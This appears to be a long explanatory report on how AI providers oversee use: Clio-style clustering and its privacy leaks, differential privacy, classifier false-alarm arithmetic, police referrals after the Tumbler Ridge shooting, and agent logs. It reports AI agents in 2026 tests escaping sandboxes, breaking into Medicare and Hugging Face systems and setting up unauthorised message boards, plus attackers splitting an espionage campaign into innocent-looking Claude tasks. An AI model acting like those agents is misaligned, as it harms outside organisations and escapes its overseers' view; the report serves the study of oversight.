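The 94% probably overstates Clio's accuracy in real use. Claude models both wrote and summarised the test conversations, and real conversations are less tidy. Clio was also given the list of 20 topics and only had to sort its small clusters among them. When it had to produce its own broad categories, most were sensible, but it put many conversations about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

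A language model graded privacy across a sample of 5,000 real conversations, on a scale from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of Claude's summaries of them. Nearly all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

The grader was right 98% of the time on a separate test set, so it could have missed a few leaks. A clean result is also weaker evidence when fewer descriptions are checked. If an auditor finds no leaks in 100 descriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

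### What Clio has revealed

Clio's first published results came from a million conversations in October 2024. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%. In some of the thousands of smaller clusters, people asked Claude to interpret their dreams or run a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elderly care.

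The abuse cases are a better argument for the method, because checking conversations one at a time would have missed some of them. In one cluster, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and found a network of automated accounts producing spam. In another, many accounts were using the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it can detect this kind of coordination even when the wording varies too much for a simple text search.

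These safety investigations have weaker privacy protections than research runs do. Anthropic does not apply the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* promises that employees get no access to raw conversations and that Clio never analyses a specific individual. That is true of the research runs, but a user could easily think it covers everything Anthropic does with Clio.

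Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. Claude rated 500,000 conversations by how concerning they were, and staff looked for clusters where these ratings didn't match the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers both make, because it relies on Claude's ratings being correct.

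Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that let outside researchers use the tool. They came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Both findings are relevant to how well people supervise AI, but they depend on Claude's judgement of what is consequential and who is in charge. Anthropic's 2024 accuracy figures cover only conversation topics, not judgements like these.

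### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI took a different approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025. No person read the messages while one program removed personal details and language models then sorted the messages into categories that the researchers had defined beforehand.

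Fixed categories make it easier to measure change than clusters that are redrawn each time. The share of messages unrelated to work, for example, rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. But fixed categories only capture what somebody thought to ask about. The baker's request would count as writing for work, and OpenAI wouldn't learn that shopkeepers were using ChatGPT to argue about rent.

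Computer programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with about 33% of work-related conversations in an earlier study of Claude. Chatterji and colleagues think this is partly because the two products have different users. The Claude figure also excludes conversations with no possible link to a job, which raises programming's share.

Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but people were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025. At that volume, 1.9% is roughly 50 million messages a day.

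The sample leaves out people who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of model training, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but they make the sample a poor guide to misuse, because the worst offenders may already have been banned and people may delete conversations they regret.

Chatterji and colleagues also linked some users' messages to their jobs and education. They did this in a "data clean room", where researchers submit approved queries without seeing the underlying records. The clean room returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

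### Differential privacy and what it costs

The methods described so far depend on a language model following an instruction to leave out personal details. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the published result.

Imagine running the same analysis twice, once with the baker's conversation in the data and once without it. If every possible result is almost equally likely both times, someone who reads the result can learn very little about her conversation. Formally, let *M* be the analysis, which includes some randomness, and let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that differ by one conversation. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*:

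$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one conversation can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, and at ε = 1 about 2.7 times. A second parameter, δ (delta), is a small extra allowance on top of this limit.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a method like Clio with this guarantee. The team, at Google, added random noise wherever the data could affect the output:

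- A private version of k-means produces slightly inaccurate cluster centres.
- The method adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that seem too small.
- A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200.
- The method counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common.
- A language model writes the description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

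The last step makes the guarantee hold no matter how badly the model behaves. The model can't repeat the baker's name if it receives only the words "letter", "rent" and "business".

Noise hides rare things along with private ones. At the strictest setting Liu and colleagues tested, it typically moves a keyword's count up or down by about five. That hardly matters to a keyword with a count of 200, but it can swamp one with a count of three. The private clustering lost even more detail. Between the loosest and strictest settings, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and many topics disappeared:

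| Setting | Total ε | Share of topics captured |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | – | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The totals come from adding up the ε of each private step. Even ε = 5 is a weak formal guarantee, because one conversation could make some result up to *e*⁵, or about 148, times as likely. This is a worst case, and actual leakage is usually far smaller. But an overseer who chose the "high privacy" setting would lose more than nine in ten topics and still have a fairly loose guarantee.

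Language models that compared the two kinds of description chose the private ones 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because they were more concise. But a well-written description of one topic doesn't make up for leaving out another. When a model scored the descriptions separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

The guarantee also covers each conversation separately, so if the baker has 20 conversations about her rent, the limit on what the results can reveal about her is 20 times looser. The guarantee applies only to what the provider publishes, and the provider still holds the original text.

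Google has since used the method on people's real prompts for making and editing images, which often involve their families (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, 2026). According to the paper, the summaries won't contain personal data even if the keywords do. The mathematical guarantee is weaker, since it makes such a leak unlikely but not impossible. Better methods may lose less detail, and *SHIP* (2026) compares five that offer strict guarantees.

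### Whether the summaries leak

The simplest leak happens when a summary quotes a user. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 artificial conversations, then grouped the conversations into clusters. When the summaries quoted examples from the conversations, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters whose conversations contained them. When Mehta published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and removed anything that looked like an identifier, none appeared, but the number of published clusters fell by 41%, from 54 to 32.

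The result doesn't apply directly to Clio, where Claude is told not to include private details. The test was also easy for the defence, because the filter was set up to recognise strings like the planted ones. Mehta acknowledges that the filter would miss a description such as "the only baker in town".

In a harder test, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, played an attacker trying to learn a person's illness from Clio's published summaries. They ran a copy of Clio on their own computers and added artificial medical chats to a public collection of conversations. The attacker knew a few facts about the person, such as their age and one symptom, and could plant conversations in the data. The attacker could learn the illness in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong.

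That figure came from a copy that used Qwen, a family of open models, on about 1,000 chats. The attack worked less well with Claude models, even though the attacker in these tests knew five symptoms. It succeeded for 26% of targets when there were 1,000 chats and 2% when there were 100,000. Even 2% is a serious failure if the secret is a diagnosis. Annamalai and colleagues also found that a language model could not reliably check the summaries for leaks.

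They reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and described several defences it was exploring. In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of an outside audit. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a privacy group at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's results, and couldn't. However, the group linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

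The audit and the attack tested different things. The Imperial group worked from published results. In its list of threats, Anthropic treats planted conversations as too impractical to be a serious risk. An attacker wouldn't know when the study was sampling or what it was asking, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample and then get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance.

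Anthropic's argument is stronger when the attacker is targeting one particular person. If a study samples one conversation in every 1,000, the target's conversation has only a 0.1% chance of being in the data. The protection is weaker if the attacker is willing to expose anyone, or if a provider analyses most of its traffic. Because this protection comes from sampling, it doesn't show that Claude reliably removes private facts.

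### What disappears from view

Minimum cluster sizes protect privacy by hiding rare behaviour, but some of the worst harms are rare. Suppose a tool drops every group with fewer than 50 conversations. In a sample of 250,000, it will usually hide anything that happens less often than once in 5,000 conversations. Severe "action distortion", which the study of disempowerment found in about 1 in 6,000 conversations, would occur about 42 times in that sample, so the tool would drop it. In the study's own 1.5 million conversations, it would occur about 250 times. A bigger sample helps with uncommon problems, but a single catastrophic conversation can't form a large enough group to appear, whatever the sample size. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding such a conversation and can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

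If a researcher asks Claude what it did wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a fault every time. The instructions for naming clusters make this worse by encouraging titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic warns that ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreeing with a user "uncritical sycophancy". It advises researchers to use fixed categories, not these clusters, to estimate how common a harm is.

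Cluster sizes are unreliable for other reasons too. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. About 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics, but each conversation goes into only one cluster. If the baker had gone on to ask about chest pains, her conversation might still count only as a letter about rent.

An analyst would normally settle such doubts by reading some of the conversations, which these systems are designed to prevent. In the 2026 pilot, the outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that had worked well there gave misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude, but a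 subtler mistake could easily have gone unnoticed.

Sampling individual conversations also breaks up people's histories. A student who asks for help with one paragraph a night for 60 nights looks like 60 people who each want a little proofreading, when Claude may have written most of a dissertation. To see that, researchers need the student's complete history. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with a separate OpenAI study, collected complete histories from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A script on each volunteer's device removed names and contact details before the upload. According to the paper, no automatic method reliably removes everything identifying, because people describe their workplaces, their lives and other people. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and people with more to hide are probably less likely to take part.

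Even a complete history wouldn't show whether the baker's letter persuaded her landlord.

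## How dangerous use and users in distress are flagged, and what follows a flag

Summaries of large groups can't pick out one person who is planning an attack or thinking of suicide, so AI providers also screen individual conversations. Software screens them first, staff review some of what it flags, and a few cases go to the police. Dangerous conversations are so rare that most flags can be false alarms even when the software is very accurate. Even when a flag is right, staff have to judge from the text alone whether the person means what they wrote.

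### From the classifier to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence by ChatGPT users. Automated systems examine what people write and how they behave on the service, using tools that include classifiers, blocklists, hash-matching (which recognises copies of known files by their digital fingerprints) and reasoning models, which work through a case in writing before they answer. A provider can run a fast classifier on everything and have a slower model recheck whatever it flags before any person sees it. OpenAI doesn't disclose the order in which its tools run or what score triggers a flag.

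Trained staff then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for investigation:

| Step | Who decides | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software | Signs of a possible violation or of harmful activity |
| Ban | Trained reviewers | A serious enough breach of the usage policies |
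| In-depth investigation | Trained reviewers | Indicators of potentially serious harm in the real world |
| Report to police | OpenAI, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases | An "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others |
| Notice to a parent | Software and trained reviewers | Possible signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to the parent's |

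OpenAI can ban a user just for breaking its rules, but before reporting a user to the police it has to judge what that person will do next. It can therefore ban someone it considers dangerous without thinking the danger is great enough to report. Banned users can appeal, and OpenAI tries to find and close any other accounts they have.

"Imminent" and "credible" have no numerical threshold, so a lot depends on who applies them. Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, gave evidence to the Southport Inquiry in November 2026. The British public inquiry was set up after the murder of three girls in 2024. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, Fishman said that experts in the company's legal team make these judgement calls.

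The police can also go to the company themselves and ask for user data. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to disclose data only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

OpenAI handles suicide differently. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI relies mainly on ChatGPT, which it trains to respond with sympathy and direct people to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. The company admitted that this training can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld.

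The two routes assume that staff can tell a danger to others from a danger to oneself, but the same person can be both.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider screens one million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous, using a classifier with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The classifier flags 95 of the dangerous conversations and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is:

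$$\frac{95}{95 + 5{,}000} \approx 1.9\%$$

Reviewing the 5,095 flags at five minutes each would take one person about 425 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work. One in every 54 conversations they read would be dangerous, and they might well start dismissing flags out of habit.

OpenAI makes the same point with a medical comparison in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

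Lowering the classifier's cut-off could catch more of the remaining five conversations, but it would add a lot of review work. Suppose the lower cut-off raises the detection rate to 99% and the false-positive rate to 2%. The provider catches four more dangerous conversations but has to review about 15,000 more harmless ones, which takes another 1,250 hours.

A second check on the flagged conversations can save much more time than it takes. In the table below, both the good and weak versions of this check keep 90% of the dangerous conversations that reach them. The good version also keeps 2% of the harmless ones, while the weak version keeps 20%.

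| | Classifier alone | With a good second check | With a weak second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations sent to staff (of 100) | 95 | about 86 | about 86 |
| Harmless conversations sent to staff | 5,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 46% | 7.9% |
| Review time | 425 hours | 15 hours | 90 hours |

The weak version may be closer to what a provider would get, because the harmless conversations that reach the second check are those the first has already flagged as dangerous. If both models tend to mistake a crime writer's questions for a murderer's, the second check removes few false alarms. Either version also wrongly clears nine or ten dangerous conversations that the classifier had caught.

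Better detection can improve precision without losing real cases. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), in early tests it flagged 48% fewer images and found the same number of abusive ones. If an older tool flagged 1,000 images and 300 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find all 300, so precision would rise from 30% to 58%. Images are easier to classify than text because abuse is usually visible in the picture, whereas a violent sentence could be a plan, a joke or part of a novel.

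A provider would struggle to confirm the 95% by sampling unflagged conversations, because only five of the almost 995,000 in the example are dangerous. Staff who read 10,000 at random would spend over 800 hours and have about a 5% chance of finding even one of the five. Providers therefore have to rely on test conversations, which may be easier to recognise than the real ones.

At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, a tool that wrongly flagged 0.5% of them would produce 13 million false alarms daily, more than any company's staff could read. Either the software's actual false-positive rate is much lower than 0.5%, or software dismisses most of the flags.

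### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of three kinds of distress:

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

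TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) points out that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users is over a million people. By the same arithmetic, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed definitions of each kind of distress, having outside clinicians review them, and measuring how often real conversations matched. It calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially. Because these conversations are so rare, a small change in the method can change the total a lot, and OpenAI expects to keep revising its definitions and tools. A later figure of 0.20% might mean that more users were in distress, or only that OpenAI had changed how it measured distress.

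If 0.10% of users discuss suicidal plans in a given week, and OpenAI's system detects 90% of them but also wrongly counts 6 in every 10,000 other users, it will report 0.15%. Two-fifths of the people in that figure will be false alarms. A nurse asking about a patient's suicide plan might be one of them. The true share could also be higher than the estimate, because the user figure leaves out people who only hint at what they intend. OpenAI did not publish the error rates needed to tell whether its estimate is too high or too low. Signs of psychosis in a chat are also not enough to diagnose it.

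For most of these users, a flag leads only to a different answer from the chatbot. OpenAI estimates that an update in October 2025 cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers in real conversations by 65% to 80%, depending on the kind of distress. It also tested the new model on over 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it chose because models tend to fail on them. OpenAI's automated grader rated 91% of the new model's answers as meeting the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version.

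OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists compare more than 1,800 answers. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, the older model with the sycophancy problem. This is better evidence than the automated score because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's software grading OpenAI's model. But the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable. When experts disagree about the right answer to a person in crisis, a classifier can't match all of them.

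### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot dead her mother and brother at home and six people at the local secondary school, then killed herself. OpenAI had banned one of her ChatGPT accounts in June 2025.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the shooter's account. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to report it to the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a report required. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports an earlier company statement that staff considered a referral and decided against it. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build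 3D-printed weapons* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some worried employees had urged the company to alert the authorities.

The classifier flagged the user, and the reviewers recognised that the user had broken the rules. If there was a failure, it was the decision not to report the user. A lower threshold for reporting might have made a difference in June 2025, but a more sensitive classifier would not have.

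It is less certain what the reviewers saw, because OpenAI hasn't published the conversations. According to CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), Mother Jones reported that the company closed the shooter's account because she had asked about mass-killing scenarios set in a famous real shopping mall. A real location makes a scenario look more like a plan, but the report didn't disclose its sources. OpenAI is challenging a provincial order to hand over documents about her use of ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

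After the ban, she kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return didn't connect to her. The company found the account only after her name became public. Mother Jones, whose reporter reviewed material from her chat history, says she repeatedly discussed firearms between June 2025 and February 2026, and also discussed suicide and fantasies of mass shootings in that period. O'Leary doesn't mention whether OpenAI's software flagged any of this. If it did, a reviewer who knew about the earlier ban would have had a far stronger reason to call the police than one who thought she was a new customer.

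A ban without a report can make a case harder to follow. The company can no longer monitor the person through the known account, the police have not been told, and the person may open another account with no record of earlier flags.

O'Leary says that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss an attack's target, means and timing before the company can treat it as imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She writes that under these criteria OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

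She dates the work with experts on these criteria to "several months" before her letter, so it probably began before the shooting. She doesn't mention applying the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. If the company had done so in time, it might have reported the account while the user was still alive. By September 2026, OpenAI had undertaken a review of past cases, according to a statement from the AI minister's office reported in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. The office added that the company was now in direct contact with the cybercrime centre of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that it was too early to call the changes sufficient.

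OpenAI announced further measures on 30 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person. If this happens several times, the company may temporarily suspend the account, according to the French article *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

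OpenAI also disclosed that it had made over 200 police referrals between July and September, or more than two a day. Rijo points out that it gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to an arrest. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including them.

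British Columbia sued OpenAI in a California federal court in September 2026. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* quotes the claim that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". A call might have done so, but it would have come eight months before the attack, and its effect would have depended on what officers could find and legally do. Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company.

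DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is "deeply sorry" that the company didn't alert the police. The decision looks plainly wrong in hindsight, but to judge the threshold OpenAI was using, we would need to know how many other accounts looked like this one in June 2025 and belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If there were five, OpenAI should have reported all six, but if there were 50,000, the police might have missed this one among so many reports.

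### The espionage campaign of 2025

A threat can also consist of requests that each look harmless. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful succeeded. It attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but doesn't give its evidence.

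The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, so a reviewer who read only one would have had no good reason to flag it. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

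According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the activity eventually triggered detection. Several other patterns then helped its investigators work out what was going on:

- At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several per second, which is too fast for a person at a keyboard.
- Claude took in far more data than it wrote out. This suggested that it was sorting through stolen information, not explaining things to a reader.
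- The work continued across sessions over several days and against several targets at once.

None of these patterns proves a crime, because genuine security testers also use automation to probe systems quickly. But a genuine tester has the client's permission, which an investigator can confirm by asking the client. Reviewers of a violent conversation have no comparable way to check what a user intends without involving someone who knows the user.

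Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. Its threat intelligence team banned accounts as it found them. The company also notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect automated attacks earlier.

The company presents the case as a success for its monitoring. It was a partial success, because the investigation exposed an operation designed to look like routine work, but only after the attackers had got into some of their targets. A system that needs sustained activity to recognise an attack will always give the attacker some time. Clustering has the same weakness, because it needs enough similar requests to form a group.

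Anthropic could also see only the part of the campaign that went through Claude. It argues that attackers probably use other leading models in similar ways. That's a reasonable guess, but Anthropic can't confirm it from its own records.

### When a provider should report someone

Early reports can lead to action before anyone is hurt. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026), OpenAI's software flagged a former Goldman Sachs analyst's threats to kill his ex-girlfriend. An employee reviewed the messages, and the company told the FBI, which passed the information to investigators in Palm Beach, Florida. The referral led to his arrest. A court gave him eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her or owning firearms, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*,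 a Ukrainian report that cites the German newspaper *Bild*. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the threats, but his ex-girlfriend is surely safer because the company reported them.

A mistaken report can harm someone who has done nothing. Rijo describes a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and ordered him to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators saw only half of the conversation, and a violent message can read very differently when the chatbot has just invited the user to continue a story.

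A rough rule for deciding when to report weighs these costs against each other. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *e* the chance that a report prevents the attack, *H* the harm the attack would do, and *C* the harm a report does to a harmless person. A report is worthwhile when:

$$p\,e\,H > (1-p)\,C$$

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken report, and a report has a 10% chance of preventing it, the provider should report anyone whose threat has more than about a 1% chance of being real. In the earlier example, 1.9% of the classifier's flags were real threats, so under this rule the provider would send all 5,095 flags straight to the police.

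The police could not investigate that many reports properly, so each would be less likely to prevent anything. If the chance fell from 10% to 1%, the threshold would rise to about 9%, and the unreviewed flags, taken as a group, would not meet it. YouTube made a similar argument about hate speech to the Southport Inquiry. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* quotes Alexander Rawle, YouTube's head of UK public policy, as calling it "impractical" to report every item the company removes. This doesn't mean a provider should report almost nothing, because hate speech is far more common than a plan to attack a named school, and human review can remove most false alarms before they reach the police.

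The same rule helps explain why OpenAI treats suicide separately. A police visit may frighten or humiliate someone who really is suicidal, so reporting them to the police can do harm even when the flag is correct. A chatbot message with a helpline number does little harm if the flag is wrong, so a provider can reasonably send one on weak evidence. The potential harm from telling a parent or a trusted friend is somewhere in between.

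Even a low false-positive rate per conversation can put frequent users at high risk of a false flag. At a rate of 0.5%, someone who has 200 harmless conversations a year has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. In practice, the errors would probably be concentrated among people who have innocent reasons to write about violence, such as novelists, historians and victims of abuse. A reviewer should be able to dismiss most of these flags, but would have to read what the person wrote to do so.

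Users objected when OpenAI described its police referrals in August 2025. Futurism asked how the company would know where a user was, and how it would guard against "swatting", making false threats in someone else's name so that armed police raid their home. A provider could reduce the risk of swatting by checking whether the account's history fits the threat, but its staff would have to read more of the user's private conversations.

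Some people will also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think the police might read what they write. If 1% of the 1.2 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week stopped for this reason, 12,000 people would no longer see the crisis line that ChatGPT should offer them. Some of them might talk to a friend or a doctor instead, which could be better for them, but others chose a chatbot because they had nobody else to tell. OpenAI's promise not to refer self-harm cases to the police reassures only users who know about it and believe it. People who plan to hurt others also have a reason to leave, and some can switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no provider sees the conversation.

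## What records show when AI agents work longer and faster than people can follow

When an AI agent works alone for hours or days, people mostly learn what it did from logs, usually afterwards. Good logs let investigators reconstruct events in great detail, but nobody can read them all as they come in. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took weeks or months to discover some of their own agents' break-ins at other organisations.

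### What is missing when no user is present

Chatbot users' reactions are flawed evidence, but they show the company where to look for problems. When an agent runs by itself, its record is a log of commands, results and written reasoning, with no reaction from anyone. Anyone it harms may have no connection with the company.

In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research medical spending in Australia in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. A person who had asked for these figures might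 have wondered where they came from, but in a test the answer usually goes to a grading program instead of a person.

When agents work without users, the first warning of a problem may be a side effect of their work. On 4 July 2026, agents in OpenAI's research systems overloaded an internal server that supplied them with software, and it stopped working. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server. Rebuilding it also erased a message board that agents had set up there without permission, though the leaders of the response didn't know the board existed.

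In late May, another team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't. The company had people looking at the evidence, but nobody connected the two observations. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

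### How many people it would take to read everything

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Suppose each agent takes one action a minute and a reviewer needs ten seconds to check an action. In a day, the agents take:

$$30{,}000 \times 60 \times 24 = 43.2 \text{ million actions}$$

Checking 43.2 million agent actions at ten seconds each would take 120,000 hours, which is a day's work for 15,000 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Ten seconds is enough to glance at a command, but not to find out what the agent read an hour earlier. At a minute per action, a company would need 90,000 reviewers to finish in a day.

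Reading even a few complete runs is slow too. Some transcripts from OpenAI's July tests ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, so someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read them, and longer if the logs were full of code.

A reviewer can save time by checking only the finished work, but the volume of finished work is growing too. GitHub, the website where most programmers store their code, received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 weekly average, and that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic.

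### Who noticed the incidents of 2026, and when

Two more sets of break-ins happened during tests of how well models can attack computer systems. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

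| Incident | When the agents acted | When the provider noticed | When the affected organisation noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August, in a review of past runs | 11 September, from an email OpenAI had sent the day before |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From 11 July | 19 July, from an alert about OpenAI's own systems; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 16 July, when it announced the attack |
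| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 23–24 July, in a review of past runs | Two had not noticed; Anthropic told all three on 27 July |

Anthropic had held evidence of the earliest incident since April but didn't start looking for incidents until about three months later. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after hearing about OpenAI's case, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan (2026), *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed, according to the headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*.

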